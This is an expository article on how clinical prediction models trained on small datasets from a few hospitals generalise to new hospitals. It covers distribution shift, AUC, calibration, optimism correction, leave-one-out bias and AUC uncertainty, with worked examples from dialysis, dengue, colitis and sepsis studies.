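# Out-of-distribution generalisation from small datasets: overfitting to training groups and transfer by meta-learned initialisations

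## Groups, distribution shift and AUC

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a predictive model to work on data from a source that supplied none of its training data. Suppose a research team uses the records of a few hundred patients from four hospitals to train a model that estimates each patient's risk of dying within a month. If a fifth hospital then uses the model, its patients may be older or sicker, its laboratory may use other instruments, and its doctors may treat the same illness differently. The model will often do much worse there than at the first four. The small dataset makes this worse, because a flexible model can easily learn patterns that arose by chance or that hold only at those four hospitals. One proposed remedy is meta-learning, which trains a model on many related prediction problems so that it can adapt to a new one from a handful of examples.

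Datasets of this size are common in medicine. For example, *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* used data from 328 dialysis patients at four centres, none of which contributed more than 100 patients.

### Holding out a whole group

A group is a set of examples that share a source, such as a hospital, clinical trial, treatment arm or region. "Domain", "cluster", "centre" and "environment" have much the same meaning in the literature. A held-out group is one whose outcomes are used only for testing.

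The most common way to test a model ignores groups. Researchers shuffle all the patients and set some aside, or they cut the shuffled patients into ten parts ("folds") and test on each part a model trained on the other nine. Either way, every hospital normally has patients on both sides of the split, which can hide how the model would perform at a new hospital. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) divided 813 patient stays into ten folds and spread each hospital's stays across them. One of its models used a separate constant for each hospital to raise or lower every prediction made there. In the ten-fold test, the model could always estimate this constant from the hospital's other patients. For 626 stays at 20 further hospitals, it had to predict without one. The ten-fold score therefore measured the model with a correction that would not be available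 at a new hospital.

Leave-one-group-out validation trains a model on all groups but one, tests it on the group left out, and repeats this for each group. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call it internal-external cross-validation and give the example of ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts deterioration in adults with acute covid-19. Its developers had data on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. For each region, they trained a model on the other eight and tested it on that region. The AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. So performance does not always fall in a held-out group, although these groups were large, with more than 3,000 patients in even the smallest.

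A random split is still the right test for a hospital that wants predictions about its own future patients. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) argue in *Model validation in machine learning* that the choice of split depends on what will be new when the model goes into use. If the hospital will be new, repeating a random split a hundred times only makes the wrong estimate more stable. Baygin and colleagues also count 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units for any claim about new people. By the same reasoning, 300 patients from four hospitals are four units for a claim about new hospitals, and a leave-one-group-out estimate from so few is very uncertain. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of cardiovascular risk models, cautions that leave-one-group-out validation does not guarantee transfer to care settings absent from the dataset, so results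 from four teaching hospitals are weak evidence about a rural clinic.

### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between training and test data in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), the rate of the outcome, P(Y), or the probability of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, P(Y|X). Here X stands for the inputs, such as age and blood counts, and Y for the outcome.

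In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, as when a model trained on younger patients is used at a hospital with older ones. This would not harm a model that had learned P(Y|X) correctly for all ages, but a model learns it only where it has data. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* (Lu, Li and Evans, 2025) predicted dengue fever from age, white blood cell count and platelet count in five datasets from different countries. A model trained on Thai children and tested on Indonesian patients aged 1 to 98 had an AUC of 0.547, barely better than guessing. A model of the same form trained on other Indonesian patients reached 0.89. The AUC of the models trained on children rose when they were tested only on patients under 16.

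**Outcome rates.** P(Y) changes, but patients with the disease look the same as before, and so do patients without it. This is label shift. In the dengue data the share of patients who had the disease ran from 16% in the Philippines to 61% in Thailand. A model trained where the disease is rare will give probabilities that are too low where it is common. If the new rate is known, Bayes' rule corrects each predicted probability p:

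$$p' = \frac{\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}}\,p}{\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}}\,p + \frac{1-\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}\,(1-p)}$$

Here π is the share of patients with the disease in each dataset. If that share is 30% in training and 60% at the new hospital, the correction changes a predicted probability of 0.40 to 0.70. It improved the fit in 20 of the 28 training-test pairs that Lu and colleagues tried, so a changed disease rate was often part of the problem, but it was rarely clear that it was the whole problem.

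**Relation of inputs to outcome.** P(Y|X) itself changes, so the same inputs now imply a different risk. This is usually called concept shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The investigators first try giving more weight to the training patients who resemble the new hospital's patients, a standard remedy for a shift in inputs, but this does not help, and the solution is to calibrate the monitors. A new treatment protocol can have a similar effect. Once patients with a certain profile start to receive a better drug, that profile no longer predicts death as strongly.

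Pure cases are rare, and Butler and colleagues consider mixed shifts more common than not in healthcare. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) compared 48 input measurements across three intensive-care databases, one Swiss and two American. Seven measurements differed by a medium or large amount between the two American databases, and 16 to 18 did between the Swiss database and each American one.

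### AUC, calibration and balanced accuracy

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome (a positive) than to a random patient who did not (a negative).

The AUC is easy to work out by hand for a few patients. Suppose a model gives three positives the scores 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, and four negatives the scores 0.70, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive at 0.90 outscores all four negatives, the one at 0.60 outscores three, and the one at 0.40 outscores two. The model has therefore ordered 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, and the AUC is 9/12 = 0.75. A tie would count as half a correct pair. In a small test set, one patient can change the AUC a lot. If the lowest positive had scored 0.50 instead of 0.40, the AUC would have been 10/12,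 or 0.83.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether the probabilities are right. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would not change, but even a woman at extreme risk would be advised against advanced surgery. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, therefore has to be checked separately. In a validation on 894 women, ADNEX had a high AUC of 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, cite a larger error, in which an American intensive-care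 model overestimated the risk of death in Japanese patients more than twofold.

AUC also doesn't determine the threshold, the probability above which doctors act. A threshold that works well for one group may work badly for another. In the dengue study, the thresholds for the separate datasets ranged from 0.21 to 0.64. When one of these was used on a new dataset, the model often caught most of the sick patients but raised many false alarms, or raised few false alarms but missed many of the sick.

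Balanced accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold. It is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the model classifies correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, the model in the worked example gets two of three positives and three of four negatives right, so its balanced accuracy is (0.67 + 0.75)/2 = 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5, however rare the outcome is. Dividing the seven scores by 100 without changing the threshold makes the model classify every patient as negative, so its balanced accuracy drops to 0.5 while its AUC remains 0.75. Balanced accuracy can therefore fall at a new hospital only because the threshold is in the wrong place. It also treats the two error rates as equally serious, which is a weakness in medicine. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it for this kind of reason.

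AUC can also fall when the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that AUC depends on the mix of patients. For example, a model that ranks patients largely by age will tend to have a lower AUC at a hospital where everybody is over 80, because their ages vary less.

### Overfitting to patients and overfitting to groups

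A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data, which may be specific to individual patients. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this by drawing samples of different sizes from data on 20,207 trauma patients. They gave a simple model four real predictors of death and ten columns of noise. In small samples the model fitted the noise, and its AUC on the patients it was trained on ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. With all the data, the AUC was 0.815. This kind of overfitting shrinks as the number of patients grows, and a random split detects it because the noise differs in the test patients.

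A misleading pattern may also be shared across a whole hospital. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only for patients they are already worried about. A model trained there can learn to treat having had the test as a sign of danger. This pattern also holds for the hospital's future patients, so using it improves the model's score on a random split. But it is useless at a hospital that tests everybody. Adding patients from other hospitals to the training data might correct the pattern, while adding more from the first hospital would only reinforce it.

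*Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, a study of respiratory infections at seven hospitals in Sichuan, found a loss of this second kind even with more than 18,000 training samples in every round. The AUC, averaged over classes, was 0.770 in internal validation and 0.684 when the test hospital was left out of training. All seven hospitals follow the same surveillance protocol and laboratory workflow, so the AUC could well be lower at a hospital outside the province. A separate calculation is needed to determine how much of a gap between training and test AUC comes from each kind of overfitting.

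### What the new group can supply

What anyone can do about a shift depends on what the new hospital has to offer before it starts using the model.

When a new group offers no data at all, the model has to work there without adaptation, a problem that machine-learning researchers call domain generalisation. Methods for it usually look for a relation between inputs and outcome that holds in all the training groups, in the hope that it will also hold in the new one. Some shifts defeat any such method. In *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020) construct an example in which identical inputs have opposite labels in two groups. Any single fixed rule gets at least half of those ambiguous cases wrong.

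The hospital may have **unlabelled data**, meaning patient records without the outcomes. These show how the inputs have shifted, and sometimes they also help show how the inputs relate to the outcome. In a handwriting example from Zhang and colleagues, a character could be a "2" or an "a" depending on who wrote it. Their model read it correctly after adapting to 50 unlabelled characters from the same writer, which included other examples of both. Unlabelled data can help in this way only if the inputs and their relation to the outcome vary together from group to group. Even the rate of a disease is hard to estimate without labels. Lu and colleagues tried three ways of estimating it from the dengue model's predictions, and none was consistently reliable.

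Or the hospital may have **a few labelled examples**, say twenty patients whose outcomes it knows. Only labels can show directly that the relation between predictors and outcome has changed. The simplest way to use them is to shift all predicted risks up or down until their average matches the observed rate. In simulations by Elayan and colleagues, this often beat training on the new population alone, but it did poorly when the relation had changed, because moving every prediction in the same direction cannot correct a wrong weight on one predictor. Fine-tuning goes further by continuing to train all or part of the model on the new examples. Standard meta-learning also uses labelled examples from the new group. *Domain generalization through meta-learning* (Gholamzadeh Khoee, Yu and Feldt, 2024) distinguishes it from variants designed for groups that supply no data in advance.

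A method built for one of these situations may not work in another. For example, meta-learned starting weights are designed for quick fine-tuning, so they offer no obvious advantage to a hospital that has no labels to fine-tune on. The best method also depends on the number of labels. When Tranchellini and colleagues moved sepsis models between intensive-care databases, pooling the old and new data was among the best strategies with up to 8,000 labelled stays from the new site, and again with more than 32,000. Between those sizes, methods that align the features of the two sites gave the steadiest gains. Fine-tuning, the usual choice, consistently did worse. The study's smallest category is still hundreds of times larger than a set of twenty patients, so the same ranking cannot be assumed to hold for a hospital with only twenty.

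## What the gap between training and test AUC measures

A model's apparent AUC, the AUC on its own training examples, is usually higher than its AUC on a held-out group. It is tempting to read the difference as a measure of overfitting, but it combines two losses with different remedies. Separating them takes a third figure, the AUC on new patients from the same groups that supplied the training data:

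$$\underbrace{A_{\text{apparent}} - A_{\text{held-out}}}_{\text{gap}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{apparent}} - A_{\text{same groups}})}_{\text{optimism}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{same groups}} - A_{\text{held-out}})}_{\text{shift loss}}$$

Optimism comes from overfitting to individual patients, and more data from the same hospitals will usually reduce it. Shift loss, the further fall in AUC at a hospital that supplied no training data, may remain. Shift loss is the main concern when researchers apply a model trained on one antipsychotic trial to another.

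### The gap in two multi-hospital studies

*Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy in maintenance hemodialysis* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the dialysis study mentioned earlier, provides all three figures. It used logistic regression to identify patients whose actual use of medicines differed from their prescriptions, as it did for 256 of the 328. The predictors were whether the patient lived in a city, monthly income, and a questionnaire score for beliefs about medicines. The apparent AUC was 0.723, the estimate for new patients at the same four centres was 0.701, and leave-one-centre-out validation gave 0.601. Optimism was therefore 0.022 and shift loss 0.100, so about four-fifths of the gap appeared only when the model was tested at a new centre.

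Both figures are rough. Lin and colleagues chose the predictors after analysing all four centres, and neither test repeated that selection, so the true optimism is probably larger than 0.022 and even 0.601 may be too high. However, each model in the leave-one-centre-out test was trained on only 228 to 258 patients instead of 328, so part of the 0.100 may be due to having less data.

Calibration worsened more than the AUC did. The calibration slope comes from a regression of the actual outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted probabilities. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that the predictions are too extreme. The slope was 0.867 for new patients at the same centres and 0.362 for patients at held-out centres. At the held-out centres, where the regression's intercept was 0.722, a predicted probability of 50% corresponded to an actual rate of about 67%, and 90% to about 82%. Slopes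 for single centres ranged from 0.059, where the predictions were almost unrelated to the outcome, to 1.992, where they were not extreme enough, so no single correction could fix both.

The gap was much smaller in *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka*, where Das, Kundu and Tanny (2026) predicted recorded deaths among 1,782 patients at four hospitals. The apparent AUC was 0.769 and the leave-one-hospital-out AUC was 0.753. They did not estimate optimism, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.016 gap was optimism and how much was shift loss. Unless optimism was negative, the shift loss was at most 0.016.

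Several features of the data favoured a small gap. There were 770 deaths for 18 coefficients, or about 43 per coefficient. In the dialysis study, the smaller outcome class had 72 patients for five coefficients, or about 14 per coefficient. Cancer stage also dominated the Dhaka model. Recorded deaths rose from 16% of patients in stage I to 79% in stage IV, and a pattern that strong probably holds in most hospitals. The four hospitals were also very similar. All are in one city, and their death rates ranged from 42.7% to 43.6%. The records come from a public dataset with no missing values, and Das and colleagues could not determine whether anyone had cleaned it or removed records before its release. The result is good evidence that the model transfers among these four hospitals, but weak evidence about how it would perform at a hospital with different patients or messier records.

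### How the bootstrap estimates optimism

Lin and colleagues had no new patients from their four centres, so they estimated the middle figure with the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the data at hand. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 328 patients at random from the 328, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients will appear more than once, and about 37% will not appear at all.
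2. Fit the model to this resample.
3. Calculate the model's AUC on the resample and its AUC on the original 328 patients. The AUC on the resample is usually higher.
4. Repeat many times (Lin and colleagues did it 1,000 times), average the differences, and subtract the average from the apparent AUC.

The resample relates to the original data roughly as the original data relate to the wider population, so the average fall in AUC from resample to original data estimates the fall from the original data to new patients. This works only if step 2 repeats everything the researchers did to build the model, including any selection of predictors, because that selection can also fit chance patterns in the data.

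Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) tested this procedure and several alternatives in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*. They simulated datasets of 50 or 100 patients with five predictors, and compared each estimate with the model's AUC on 100,000 new cases. This bootstrap and a variant called the .632+ bootstrap came closest to the true AUC in 10 of the 12 scenarios. So even with very small datasets, the correction is fairly reliable for estimating how well a model will perform on more patients of the same kind.

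But like a random split, it does not measure how well the model would perform at a new hospital, because the resamples come from the same four centres as the original data.

### When the new group is harder to predict

Some groups are harder to predict than others, even for the best possible model. This difference in difficulty also contributes to shift loss, though it is neither overfitting nor a failure to transfer. *Striving for data-model efficiency* (Rolf, Packer and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example with two groups in which the same straight line relates the input to the outcome. The groups differ in how widely the inputs spread and in how much random noise affects the outcome, so the signal is weaker in one of them. Someone who knew the true line would still predict that group less well.

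The effect on AUC can be large. If the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, then

$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A hospital whose noisier measurements double the standard deviation halves d. An AUC of 0.80 then becomes 0.66, although the model has learned nothing false.

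Held-out groups can also be easier to rank than the training data. Two of the four dialysis centres had held-out AUCs of 0.789 and 0.773, both above the apparent AUC of 0.723, and one Dhaka hospital had 0.777 against an apparent 0.769. Either those patients were easier to rank or the differences were due to chance, because optimism and harmful shifts would both make the held-out AUC lower than the apparent one.

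One way to check is to train a second model on other patients from the new group and test it there. In the dengue study described earlier, a local model reached an AUC of 0.89 on Indonesian patients, for whom the model trained on Thai children had done little better than guessing. Those patients were not hard to predict, so the Thai model had failed to transfer. If the local model had done just as badly, the patients themselves might have been hard to predict. The check needs plenty of labelled patients, though. A model trained on 60 patients from a small hospital may do badly for lack of data, and its AUC is then only a lower bound on what is achievable there.

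### Pooled scores and averages of single groups

Leave-one-group-out validation trains a separate model for each held-out group, such as a hospital. Researchers can calculate an AUC within each group and average the results, or pool all the scores and calculate one AUC. The average and the pooled AUC can differ because the pooled AUC also compares patients from different hospitals, whose scores come from different models.

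For example, suppose the model tested at hospital A scores two positives at 0.40 and 0.35 and two negatives at 0.20 and 0.10, while the model tested at hospital B scores two positives at 0.90 and 0.80 and two negatives at 0.70 and 0.60. The AUC is 1 at each hospital. In the pooled data, both positives from A score below both negatives from B, so four of the 16 positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.75. With four groups of equal size and equal outcome rates, three-quarters of the pairs in a pooled AUC compare patients from different groups.

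The dialysis study's 0.601 is a pooled AUC. The AUCs for the four centres were 0.628, 0.789, 0.462 and 0.773, which average 0.663. Using this average reduces the shift loss from 0.100 to 0.038. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the 0.701 for new patients also includes pairs from different centres, although one model scored both patients in each pair. The proper counterpart to 0.663 would be an optimism-corrected AUC within each centre. The safest reading is that the shift loss was positive on average and that its size depends heavily on how it is calculated. The AUC within each centre is the relevant measure for a hospital that only ranks its own patients.

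### Why leave-one-out AUC is too low

Leave-one-out cross-validation tests on one patient at a time, but an AUC needs at least one positive and one negative, so the predictions have to be pooled across patients. Leave-one-out is popular for small datasets because it keeps nearly all the data for training, but it can make a useless model look much worse than guessing.

Geroldinger and colleagues explain the bias with 20 patients, five of whom have the outcome. Omitting a patient with the outcome leaves four positives among the 19 training patients (21%), while omitting one without it leaves five (26%). Models tend to predict close to the average rate in their training data, so the omitted positives get slightly lower scores than the omitted negatives. The example's only predictor was unrelated to the outcome, so the AUC should have been about 0.5. Leave-one-out gave 0.17 for ordinary logistic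 regression and 0 for ridge regression, which pulls predictions more strongly towards the average. In the simulations, the average error reached −0.274 in the worst scenario.

To show how much information the training average contains, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, wrote a rule that ignores the patient and returns the average training outcome with a minus sign. Its leave-one-out AUC is 1 on any dataset. Real models have the opposite bias, and its size depends a great deal on the type of model. On random data, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23, while random forests, which combine many decision trees, averaged 0.48.

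The bias affects the choice of model as well as its score. Regularisation, which limits how far a model's coefficients can move from zero, keeps predictions closer to the average, which worsens the bias. Researchers who choose the amount of regularisation by leave-one-out AUC therefore tend to choose too little, which encourages overfitting. Austin and colleagues correct this by also removing from each training set a patient with the opposite outcome to the omitted one, so that every training set has the same proportion of positives. Across 49 public datasets cut to 50 examples each, the correction raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In four published biomedical analyses, it raised the AUC by only 0.005 to 0.021. Geroldinger and colleagues instead recommend the bootstrap, repeated fivefold cross-validation, or leaving out every possible pair of one positive and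 one negative. The last option requires fitting 2,500 models for a dataset with 50 of each.

Earlier work had found the same problem. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* traced low AUCs in datasets of fewer than about 100 samples to the link between outcome rates in the training and test sets. Leave-one-out also performed poorly in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*. However, pooling is not always harmful, as pooled and averaged AUCs performed similarly in preliminary experiments cited in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*.

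Austin and colleagues studied random sets of patients, but the same arithmetic should apply to whole hospitals, whose outcome rates can differ far more. For example, if four hospitals have 100 patients each, the outcome rate could be 60% at one and 20% at the rest. A model that predicts the average rate in its training data, which comes from the three hospitals it is not tested on, gives every patient at the 60% hospital a score of 0.20 and every other patient 0.33. Its AUC within each hospital is 0.5, as it should be for a model that cannot tell patients apart, but its pooled AUC is 0.32. Unequal rates may explain part of the difference between 0.601 and 0.663 in the dialysis study. In Dhaka, where the rates were almost equal, the pooled AUC was 0.753 and the average was 0.755.

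### The standard error of an AUC

Averaging within groups avoids that bias but relies on small test sets, whose AUCs are very uncertain. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error that requires only the AUC, written A, and the numbers of positives and negatives, n₁ and n₀:

$$\text{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

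$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. These terms are needed because the pairs in an AUC overlap, so a single positive with an unusually low score can be ranked wrongly in many pairs at once. The short expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular shape for the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes barely changed the result.

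In *Diagnostic prediction of ulcerative colitis using simplified endoscopic features*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used data from 455 patients at four Chinese hospitals to distinguish ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, from other bowel inflammation. Their model combined two features seen during colonoscopy with two blood-count indices. Its AUC in the held-out hospitals ranged from 0.673 to 0.772. One hospital contributed only 54 patients, seven of whom had the disease.

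At an AUC of 0.70, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. The numerator is 0.21 + 6 × 0.048 + 46 × 0.086, or about 4.48, and the denominator is 7 × 47 = 329. The standard error is the square root of their ratio, 0.0136, which is 0.117. An approximate 95% interval of ±1.96 standard errors runs from 0.47 to 0.93, so the data from this hospital are about as consistent with a useless model as with an excellent one. The difference between the best and worst of the four hospitals, 0.099, is smaller than this standard error. Sun and colleagues advise caution about this hospital's result.

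Adding patients without the disease would hardly reduce the standard error, which would still be 0.111 with seven positives and an unlimited number of negatives. Reducing it to 0.05 at the same disease rate would take about 38 positives and 255 negatives, nearly as many people as in the entire dialysis study.

The formula agrees well with more elaborate methods. For all 455 colitis patients it gives an interval of 0.68 to 0.80, while Sun and colleagues reported 0.684 to 0.795 with the DeLong method, which uses every individual score. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the two methods on 40 sets of molecules and found that they disagreed most on the sets with only 8 and 16 positives, too few for either method to be exact. The formula also assumes independent cases, and *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns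 that it may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. Repeated recordings from the same volunteer create the same problem.

Differences between two models take even more data to establish. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two tests used on the same patients. To distinguish an AUC of 0.80 from 0.90, a study needs between 36 and 142 people with the disease and as many without, depending on the type of score and how closely the two tests agree. To distinguish 0.80 from 0.82, it needs between 909 and 3,709 of each. A dataset of a few hundred patients therefore cannot reliably show that a new training method has improved the held-out AUC by 0.02.

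### Why a small gap is no proof of quality

A model that guesses has an AUC of about 0.5 on both its training data and a held-out group, so its gap is about zero. Any change that makes a model less responsive to its inputs, such as extreme regularisation, moves it towards this result. A very flexible model may have a training AUC of 1 and a held-out AUC of 0.80. Despite its gap of 0.20, it will rank new patients better than a model with a training AUC of 0.65 and a held-out AUC of 0.64.

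The colitis study gives a mild example of a model with a smaller gap performing worse. The model with only the two colonoscopy features had an apparent AUC of 0.711 and a corrected AUC of 0.709, a gap (optimism) of 0.002. Adding the two blood indices increased the optimism to 0.006 but also raised the corrected AUC to 0.733.

The gap can also grow while transfer improves. In the 285 dialysis patients with the necessary laboratory results, Lin and colleagues added red blood cell count and uric acid to their model. The apparent AUC rose from 0.721 to 0.749 and the pooled held-out AUC from 0.576 to 0.601, so the gap widened slightly, from 0.145 to 0.148. The improvement is too small to be certain, but judged by the gap alone, the model would have seemed slightly worse. For the same reason, the plot of AUC gaps in the volunteer studies discussed later is hard to interpret without the held-out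 AUCs beside it.

### What to report beside the gap

A useful report gives each group's held-out AUC, with an interval and the numbers of positives and negatives, beside the apparent and optimism-corrected AUCs. A report for the dialysis study might look like the example below. The intervals are calculated with Hanley and McNeil's formula, assuming that 78% of patients at every centre had a discrepancy, as in the study as a whole.

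| Held-out centre | Patients | AUC | Approximate 95% interval | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 0.628 | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.230 |
| B | 100 | 0.789 | 0.70 to 0.88 | 1.279 |
| C | 70 | 0.462 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.059 |
| D | 77 | 0.773 | 0.66 to 0.88 | 1.992 |

The single figure of 0.601 does not show most of the differences between centres. The model seems to have worked at centres B and D, but at C it may have been no better than guessing. The intervals for B and C do not overlap, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The data for A are consistent with anything from a useless model to a fairly good one.

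These intervals describe uncertainty about each centre's own patients. The study has only four observations for estimating performance at a fifth centre, one AUC from each centre. Treating the four AUCs as a random sample of centres gives an average of 0.663, with a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 0.91. The range for any one new centre is wider.

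## Why models learn features of the training groups

Shift loss can come from patterns that hold in the training groups but not in the new one, like the blood-test habit described earlier. An artificial example with two features shows why a model learns such patterns and how much shift loss they cause.

### A stable feature and an unstable feature

Suppose a model has to predict whether a patient will die (y = 1) or survive (y = −1) from two measurements:

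$$x_1 = 0.5\,y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.7\,s\,y + \varepsilon_2$$

The noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign s is 1 or −1. It is the same for every patient in a group but can differ between groups.

The stable feature, x₁, could be a blood marker that rises with disease severity at every hospital. The unstable feature, x₂, could be treatment intensity. Intense treatment predicts death (s = 1) at hospitals where doctors treat the sickest patients most intensively, and survival (s = −1) at hospitals where they reserve it for patients with a good chance of recovery.

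If s = 1 in every training group, x₂ is a better predictor than x₁, and the best classifier uses both. *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations* explains that Fisher's discriminant is the best linear score for two normally distributed classes with the same covariance. With independent noise of equal size, each feature's weight is proportional to the difference between its class averages, so the score is 0.5x₁ + 0.7x₂.

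The formula A = Φ(d/√2) from the previous section gives the AUC. Within each class, the score has a variance of 0.5² + 0.7² = 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.86. In a group with s = 1, the average score is 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74 for patients who die and −0.74 for survivors. The distance d is 1.48/0.86 = 1.72, and the AUC is 0.89. In a group with s = −1, the average score is 0.25 − 0.49 = −0.24 for patients who die and 0.24 for survivors. The distance d is −0.48/0.86 = −0.56, and the AUC is 0.35. A classifier that uses only x₁ has d = 1 in every group.

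| Features used | AUC where s = 1 | AUC where s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| x₂ only | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.35 |

With millions of patients from the training groups, optimism would be zero and the whole fall from 0.89 to 0.35 would be shift loss. Leaving out x₂ lowers AUC by 0.13 at every hospital that resembles the training hospitals. If new hospitals are equally likely to have either sign, the classifier with both features averages 0.62, compared with 0.76 for the classifier without x₂. Including x₂ gives a better average only if more than about 76% of new hospitals share the training groups' sign.

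### What an AUC below 0.5 means

In the example, a classifier with an AUC of 0.35 still contains information, because reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.65. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* treats an AUC below 0.5 as a sign that the analyst has entered the direction of a test wrongly, and recommends correcting it. This is good advice for a data-entry mistake, but it does not help when a model fails in a held-out group, because the analyst would need that group's outcomes to know that the direction is wrong.

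*Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* reports this problem in forecasts for Limpopo, South Africa. Some models' accuracy was below chance in testing but well above 0.5 in training, so there was no reason from the training data to reverse their predictions. The study interprets these results as a lack of predictive skill and notes that small samples can also produce them.

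Chance is often enough to explain an AUC below 0.5. For an AUC of 0.35 from 20 positives and 20 negatives, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.52, which includes 0.5. The leave-one-out bias described earlier can also push an AUC below 0.5. A single low value, such as the 0.462 at one dialysis centre or those in the fitness data discussed later, is therefore weak evidence of a reversed relation. Clearly opposite coefficients for a particular feature in the training groups and the new group would be stronger evidence.

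### Why more patients do not replace more groups

If the two signs are equally likely and independent between groups, the chance that all G training groups have the same sign is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{G} = 2^{1-G}$$

This is 1/4 for three groups, 1/8 for four and 1/128 for eight. When all the groups agree, nothing in the training data shows that x₂ is unstable. Leave-one-group-out validation doesn't detect the problem either, since the AUC would be about 0.89 in each held-out group.

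Each extra group halves the chance of such an agreement, but extra patients in the same groups don't change it. In a group of 100 patients, the average of y times x₂ has a standard error of 0.1 and a true value of 0.7 or −0.7. So 100 patients are almost always enough to determine the sign for that group, and 10,000 would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

Real data are usually less favourable than this calculation suggests. If only one hospital in ten has s = −1, eight training groups will all have the same sign 43% of the time, although the model will then also fail at fewer new hospitals. The data may also contain many unstable features. If there are 20 with independent signs, the chance that at least one has the same sign in every training group is 15% for eight groups and 93% for four.

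Even when s differs between training groups, a model trained on the pooled data may not benefit much. Suppose researchers fit Fisher's discriminant to all the patients from eight equally large groups, seven with s = 1 and one with s = −1. The group with s = −1 lowers the weight on x₂ from 0.7 to 0.43 and leaves the weight on x₁ at 0.5. The AUC in a new group with s = −1 is then 0.46, still worse than guessing. If one group out of three has s = −1, the weight on x₂ falls to 0.16 and the AUC rises to 0.64. A method that minimised the error in the worst training group would drop x₂ in both cases and reach an AUC of 0.76.

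### The design effect

A similar limit applies to estimating a simple average, such as the death rate across hospitals. Patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another, so each additional one provides less new information than a patient from elsewhere would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. For G groups of m patients each, the effective sample size is

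$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Gm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is the design effect. Five groups of 100 patients with ρ = 0.05 have a design effect of 5.95, so the 500 patients provide about as much information as 84 independent patients. As m grows, the effective size approaches G/ρ, which is 100 here, so adding patients from the same five hospitals cannot raise it above 100. With ten groups of 50, the same number of patients would have an effective size of about 145.

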